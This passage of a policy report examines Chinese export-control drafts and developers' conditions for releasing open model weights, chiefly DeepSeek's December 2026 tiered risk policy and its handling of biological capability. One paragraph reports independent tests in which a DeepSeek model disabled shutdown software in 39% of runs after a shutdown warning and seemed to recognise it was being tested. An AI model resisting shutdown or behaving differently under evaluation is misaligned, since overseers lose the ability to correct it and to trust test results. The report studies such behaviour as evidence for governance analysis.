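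That difference makes more sense if the ministries mostly wanted to stop Chinese companies from losing technology they had chosen to keep private. ChinaTalk counts the controls on frontier models, AI chips and computing clusters among those with this aim. It links the rule on registering changes of ownership to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review later led to the deal's reversal. Under the new rule, moving a company's headquarters would no longer take its technology out of MOFCOM's reach. The Global Times commentary *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* makes a similar complaint about American funds that pressed Chinese companies they had invested in to leave China.

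Others see the catalogue as a source of bargaining power. The Hong Kong outlet HK01, in *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), argues that China is building counterweights to American technology controls in fields where it leads. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口* (2026), from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, describes the draft as retaliation for restrictions on AI chips. Recent additions to the catalogue give this view some support, because most concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, on which other countries depend.

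Automatic licences for open models weaken that leverage, since China cannot cut anyone off from weights they have already downloaded. But the ministries could withdraw the favourable treatment for future models without a new law. MOFCOM also promised extra help with technology exports for members of WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, and it could make exports harder for other countries.

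State security explains other parts of the draft better. The entries on core data and on agents for defence and government systems protect information and infrastructure. ChinaTalk also lists AI for China's minority languages among the controls that are mainly about security. Officials may not sharply distinguish security from commercial protection. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security".

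The evidence suggests that the entries serve different purposes. For large models, the most convincing explanation is keeping private technology in China, with bargaining power as a useful by-product. Preventing misuse is most convincing as an explanation for the entries on malicious code and pathogens. The ministries thus had biological danger in mind when they wrote the draft, but they treated it as a matter of laboratory methods.

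### Legal status on 4 December 2026

The comment period ended on 15 November 2026, and none of the sources discussed here reports that the ministries had adopted the new catalogue by 4 December. Only the registration duty had legal force. The catalogue, like the rest of export law, would not apply to purely domestic releases.

| Measure | Binds? | Applies to weight release? | Biological trigger? | Can stop or condition release? |
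|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed entry on large models | Not as a draft | Yes, on MOFCOM's apparent reading | No, the tests are computing, size and rank | Not in practice, if licences are automatic |
| Proposed entries on core and important data | Not as a draft | Yes, on the same reading | No, the test is the official grade of the data | Yes for core data, through a ban; hardly for important data |
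| Proposed ban on malicious-code AI | Not as a draft | Possibly, for specialised tools | No | Yes, for any model it covers |
| Proposed ban on pathogen technology | Not as a draft | Doubtful, as it describes laboratory work | Yes | Yes, if it covered a model |
| Interim registration duty | Yes, since 16 October | Yes, on MOFCOM's apparent reading | Only for pathogen technology | No, it only requires registration |

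## Developers' own conditions for releasing weights, December 2024 to December 2026

By December 2026 a Chinese developer that wanted to publish a leading model probably had to register the release with MOFCOM, but no rule required information about the model's abilities in biology. Developers decided for themselves whether those abilities mattered, and most published little about how they decided. On 3 December DeepSeek issued a policy under which it may keep a model's weights private because of its chemical or biological abilities. No earlier Chinese law, standard or guidance document links the release of weights to such abilities so directly, but the policy is DeepSeek's own and the company can change it.

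### Voluntary commitments and a framework

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, announced safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about their safety work. The commitments set no threshold of biological risk above which a company should keep its weights private.

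Developers' own conditions for releasing weights had little visible effect on what companies published. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek had tested its models for the most serious dangers. Chinese companies did not announce such results. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, *The problem with DeepSeek*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's documentation. The article acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them, and said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

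In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released over several years, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6% of them, about 31 models.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a more specific risk framework in 2025. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory says it analyses each risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities the model adds. Publishing weights changes the setting but not the abilities, since an attacker can then run the model without supervision.

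The laboratory sorts the results into zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone should not be deployed and perhaps should not be developed further. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone. It is hard to see how anyone could control the deployment of a model that is free to download, so a strict reading of the framework implies that yellow-zone models should stay private. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory that helped write it is its best-documented user.

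### What companies held back in autumn 2026

In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In November Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that leading Chinese developers were releasing models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. The table lists the main decisions.

| Company | Decision | Reported link to biology |
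|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Issued its latest flagship Qwen model without weights | None |
| Tencent | Reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in November | None |
| Moonshot AI | Did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro | None |
| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August | None |

Alibaba's decision is the hardest to interpret. Ding and Anderson report no explanation from the company, which had already kept a top model closed earlier in the year. In early December it released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. A company that sells access to its best model and gives away smaller ones to attract users would do the same even if it had no safety concerns. In late 2025 Stanford HAI was unsure whether Chinese companies could earn enough from open weights in the long run, which somewhat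 supports the commercial explanation. Whatever its reason, Alibaba kept the flagship's weights, and so the model's knowledge of pathogens, on its own servers.

Safety better explains the cuts to cyber functions, since a company gains nothing commercially from a less capable model unless the missing ability would have caused it trouble. That ability might well have caused trouble after the government proposed in October to ban exports of AI that generates malicious code. Tencent and Moonshot AI released their models after that proposal, so either avoiding the ban or preventing attacks would have been reason enough for the cuts. Z.ai's review came before the proposal was public, so it is somewhat better evidence of concern about misuse, although MOFCOM had reportedly met Z.ai and other companies in July.

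None of this extended to biology, where the draft controls gave companies no comparable reason to act. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong in November that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become great enough to do harm. His forecast does not mean that Tencent had changed a model because of it.

Removing dangerous material from training data could reduce a model's biological abilities as well as its cyber abilities. Li Xiaojian, founder of the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material makes misuse harder, though not impossible, at a reasonable cost. Since 2024, TC260 had also recommended removing weapons data.

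### What DeepSeek's policy covers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers to society from general-purpose models. 程 describes it in detail. DeepSeek names four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The policy covers risks from a model's "high-impact dual-use capabilities", according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. DeepSeek worries that AI lowers the barrier for attackers by helping them design and develop weapons.

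DeepSeek assesses publishing weights separately from offering a model through its website or API. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that this is because the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights.

DeepSeek asks three questions about a model in each area:

1. What can it do?
2. Is it inclined to do it?
3. Can the safeguards available in the chosen channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

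The second question is useful for assessing loss of control, because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. It is less useful for assessing biological misuse of open weights, because an attacker supplies the intention and can retrain a model that is inclined to refuse.

Inclinations are also difficult to measure. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report, describes 34 evaluations that Fangcun AI ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, mainly of its behaviour as an agent. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown. It also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. If a model behaves differently under test, good results on its inclinations are weak evidence of how it will behave on a stranger's computer.

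### Three levels and two sets of reference models

DeepSeek places each candidate for release at one of three levels by comparing it with other models. The strongest open-weight model in the comparison marks the boundary between L1 and L2. A candidate is placed in L3 if it reaches the level of the frontier models, the most capable in the industry, which 刘 describes as models offered through controlled channels.

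The levels are set separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model can therefore be L1 for cyberattacks and L3 for biology. Separate levels suit biological risk better than an overall ranking would, because a model such as GLM-5.2 can trail the best models overall and still do very well in virology.

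At L2 and L3, DeepSeek must also carry out a "red-line analysis", which estimates how far the model's remaining risk, after safeguards, is from the point at which the company considers it unacceptable. DeepSeek records the severity and likelihood of harm, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much the release adds to existing risk, and how much it contributes to the accumulation of risk over time. The last item addresses the main weakness of the marginal-risk test, which is that small increases add up.

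### One model at each level

To illustrate the procedure with invented figures, suppose DeepSeek trains a general language model and saves three versions as the model learns more biology. On an imaginary test of work with dangerous viruses, the strongest open-weight reference model scores 60 and the frontier reference level is 75.

| Version | Biology score | Level | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
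|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | L1 | The model must pass the applicable safety assessment |
| Second | 68 | L2 | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| Third | 80 | L3 | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

In the first version, DeepSeek assumes that a model scoring 55 adds little because an attacker can already download one that scores 60. If the lower-scoring model also passes in the other three areas, the company can publish it.

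DeepSeek's second version would give the public more biological ability than any earlier open model. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and prefer those that still work after release, which here would favour leaving details of dangerous experiments out of the training data over installing a filter on the company's website. It must also consider a staged release, but isn't required to carry one out. It could offer the model only through its API for two months, study what users asked about pathogens, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

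The test without guardrails examines the model as people would receive it, without the filters in DeepSeek's service. 程 and IT之家 list this test among the conditions for L2, while 刘 and TechNode describe it as applying to every model that DeepSeek plans to open. If 刘 and TechNode are right, the first version would need the test too.

None of the accounts mentions a test in which the model's trained refusals were also removed. Without such a test, the second version might pass because it refuses most questions about pathogens, even though it could answer them after a little retraining.

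At L3, however, DeepSeek may publish the third version only if the analysis finds a margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin. If it judges the risk unacceptable, its options include pausing the release, substituting another version or removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It could publish the second version instead, if that had passed at L2. It might also offer the third through its website and API, since it assesses those channels separately and can filter users' requests there.

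### Thresholds that move with other companies' models

Because DeepSeek compares its models with rivals' models, it does not have to determine exactly when a virology score becomes dangerous, which no one has been able to do with much confidence. It can concentrate on models that would give attackers something new.

But the levels then depend on what other companies do. If a rival published an open model that scored 70, DeepSeek's second version would drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek could produce the same effect by publishing the second version itself. A model scoring 67 would then count as L1, and DeepSeek's next, more capable model might score 74 and count as L2. By then the frontier would probably have moved beyond 75. A developer that stayed a few months behind the best closed models could keep raising the biological ability of open models without ever reaching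 L3.

Red-line analysis is supposed to prevent this, because a red line need not move when competitors improve. Whether it does depends on how firmly DeepSeek sets the line. According to Actualno, DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and on international discussions that are still at an early stage. The news accounts include no figure for biology, and 程 lists measuring the safety margin among the policy's unsolved problems. L1 models also appear to be exempt from the analysis, even if the strongest open model has already crossed a line DeepSeek would consider dangerous.

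For comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists safety policies from 12 companies, none of them Chinese. The policies commonly set a threshold at which a particular ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. A rival's release of a stronger model does not by itself change the threshold, though a company can still rewrite it.

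刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. If such delays slowed the leading closed models but not DeepSeek's, more of DeepSeek's candidate models would reach L3, where the rules on publishing are strictest.

DeepSeek also has discretion over which tests to use. In Reflection AI's tests, one model led on virology questions and another on evading DNA screening. A new model could come second in most tests and still be the best at a single dangerous task. That model might be L1 if DeepSeek averaged the results, but it would be at least L2 if DeepSeek classified it by its most dangerous result.

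Closed models are also difficult to use as the frontier reference, because the strictest of them refuse nearly all dangerous biology questions. DeepSeek could count the refusals as failures, which would make the frontier look weaker than it is and put more of its own models at L3. It could instead rely on scores that competitors publish for unfiltered versions. Either choice might change the level of a model near the boundary.

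### Who decides

DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to supervise the policy. Publishing weights at L2 or above requires the committee's approval. It has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 adds that the committee will invite outside experts when necessary.

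The engineers and lawyers on DeepSeek's committee should understand the evidence, but every permanent member described works for the company, which wants to release the model. Product managers in particular have reason to favour a release that users are waiting for. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep their own safety commitments when these conflict with their commercial interests. The policy leaves the decision to DeepSeek, so a biosecurity expert who objected could be overruled.

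DeepSeek's internal record of the safety margin has a similar weakness. Staff must write down a reason before publishing an L3 model, which is harder to do carelessly than agreeing to something in a meeting. But because the record stays inside the company, outsiders cannot use it to check whether the margin was wide or whether someone adjusted it to allow a release. DeepSeek might have good reasons for withholding parts of it, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help an attacker. The company could show the record confidentially to an independent laboratory, but the published conditions do not require that.

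### The case for openness and the promise to publish results

DeepSeek presented the policy as a way to continue releasing weights. It had described itself as "adhering to an open-source approach" in an earlier guide to its models, and it repeated the commitment in December. It cites the familiar benefits for research, innovation, outside inspection and local control of data. It also argues that organisations can adapt open models for defence, which makes them less dependent on a few closed systems that might fail.

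These are good arguments for most models. The argument about inspection applies directly to biology, because a biosecurity group with the weights can remove a model's refusals and measure what it knows, while a closed service might block the group's questions or account. Li makes the same point about outside scrutiny in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. But inspection after a release comes too late to affect the decision to release, and DeepSeek could get much of the benefit by giving a few testers access before release. The argument for defence is weaker in biology than in computer security, because a company can repair faulty software within days of learning about the fault, whereas a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

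DeepSeek also promised to publish a model card, a document describing the model and its limits, with every general-purpose release. In the card, DeepSeek will confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, and summarise the results, including those of outside tests. It will also give its main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision.

If DeepSeek keeps this promise, it will be a considerable improvement on V3.2. Readers could see whether a model counted as L2 for biology and why the committee approved it. They could also compare DeepSeek's results with those of SecureBio, CAISI or Concordia AI, and a large difference would embarrass the company. DeepSeek could still leave an unfavourable test out of a summary, and a card published on the same day as the weights gives outsiders no time to object before release.

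After a release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research on the model and accept reports of problems. It will also use licence terms that forbid the harms covered by the policy. These measures may help it judge the next model but do little about copies already downloaded. Protecting DeepSeek's unpublished weights from theft matters more for a model at L3, because keeping the weights private achieves little if someone steals them.

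### Whether any law required the policy

China's ethics-review measures probably explain the form of DeepSeek's committee. They set a minimum of seven members and call for some from outside the institution. DeepSeek's committee invites experts only when necessary, which might not satisfy the call for outside members. The measures do not mention levels of biological ability or red lines for publishing weights, so they cannot explain the rest of the policy.

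No other Chinese rule in force required it, and the October draft would not have either. DeepSeek may have expected stricter rules. Ding and Anderson report that in early November an NDRC official said China was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. A company with a published policy would be better able to influence such standards or argue that they were unnecessary.

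European law is a more likely source for the content. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, and its open-source exemptions do not cover such models. The largest Chinese training runs had probably used about twice that amount. The duties would apply to DeepSeek if it made a model above the threshold available in Europe.

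DeepSeek's policy closely resembles a model framework that METR (2025) published for companies following the EU's code of practice. METR's framework names four systemic risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. DeepSeek's list is the same except that it omits radiological and nuclear attacks. Under both documents, companies compare test results with risk tiers and check whether safeguards are adequate before a release. DeepSeek may have written the policy with European regulators in mind, or simply borrowed from a well-developed document. Neither 刘 nor 程 mentions a legal duty, and the levels based on rivals' open models look like DeepSeek's own choice.

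California's SB 53 is a less likely reason. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but Chinese models were probably still well below its computing threshold.

### The four conditions

| Measure | Binds? | Applies to weight release? | Biological trigger? | Can stop or condition release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Industry Alliance commitments (2024) | No | No specific condition | No threshold | No |
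| Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI framework (2025) | No | Through its advice on deployment | Yes, among seven risk areas | Only if a developer adopts it |
| Company decisions in autumn 2026 | No | Yes, for Alibaba's flagship and GLM-5.3 | None reported | Each company decided for itself |
| DeepSeek's policy (December 2026) | No | Yes | Yes, through the chemical and biological levels | Yes, through the company's own committee |

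DeepSeek's policy meets the second, third and fourth conditions because it applies to publishing weights, a model's biological abilities alone can put it at L2 or L3, and DeepSeek must meet requirements before uploading the weights. It fails the first condition because publishing an L3 model without a safety margin would break only DeepSeek's own policy.

A claimant could argue that the policy is a publicly declared standard, which would make DeepSeek liable under the Standardization Law for failing to meet it. But DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework for managing risk. The policy also sets no measurable limit for biology, so a court would have little to compare with the model, and even a successful claim would come after the release.

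The policy also covers only models that DeepSeek develops. If its committee refused to publish a model because of its virology skills, another Chinese company could still publish an equally capable one. A university with a protein model would not have to apply DeepSeek's levels.
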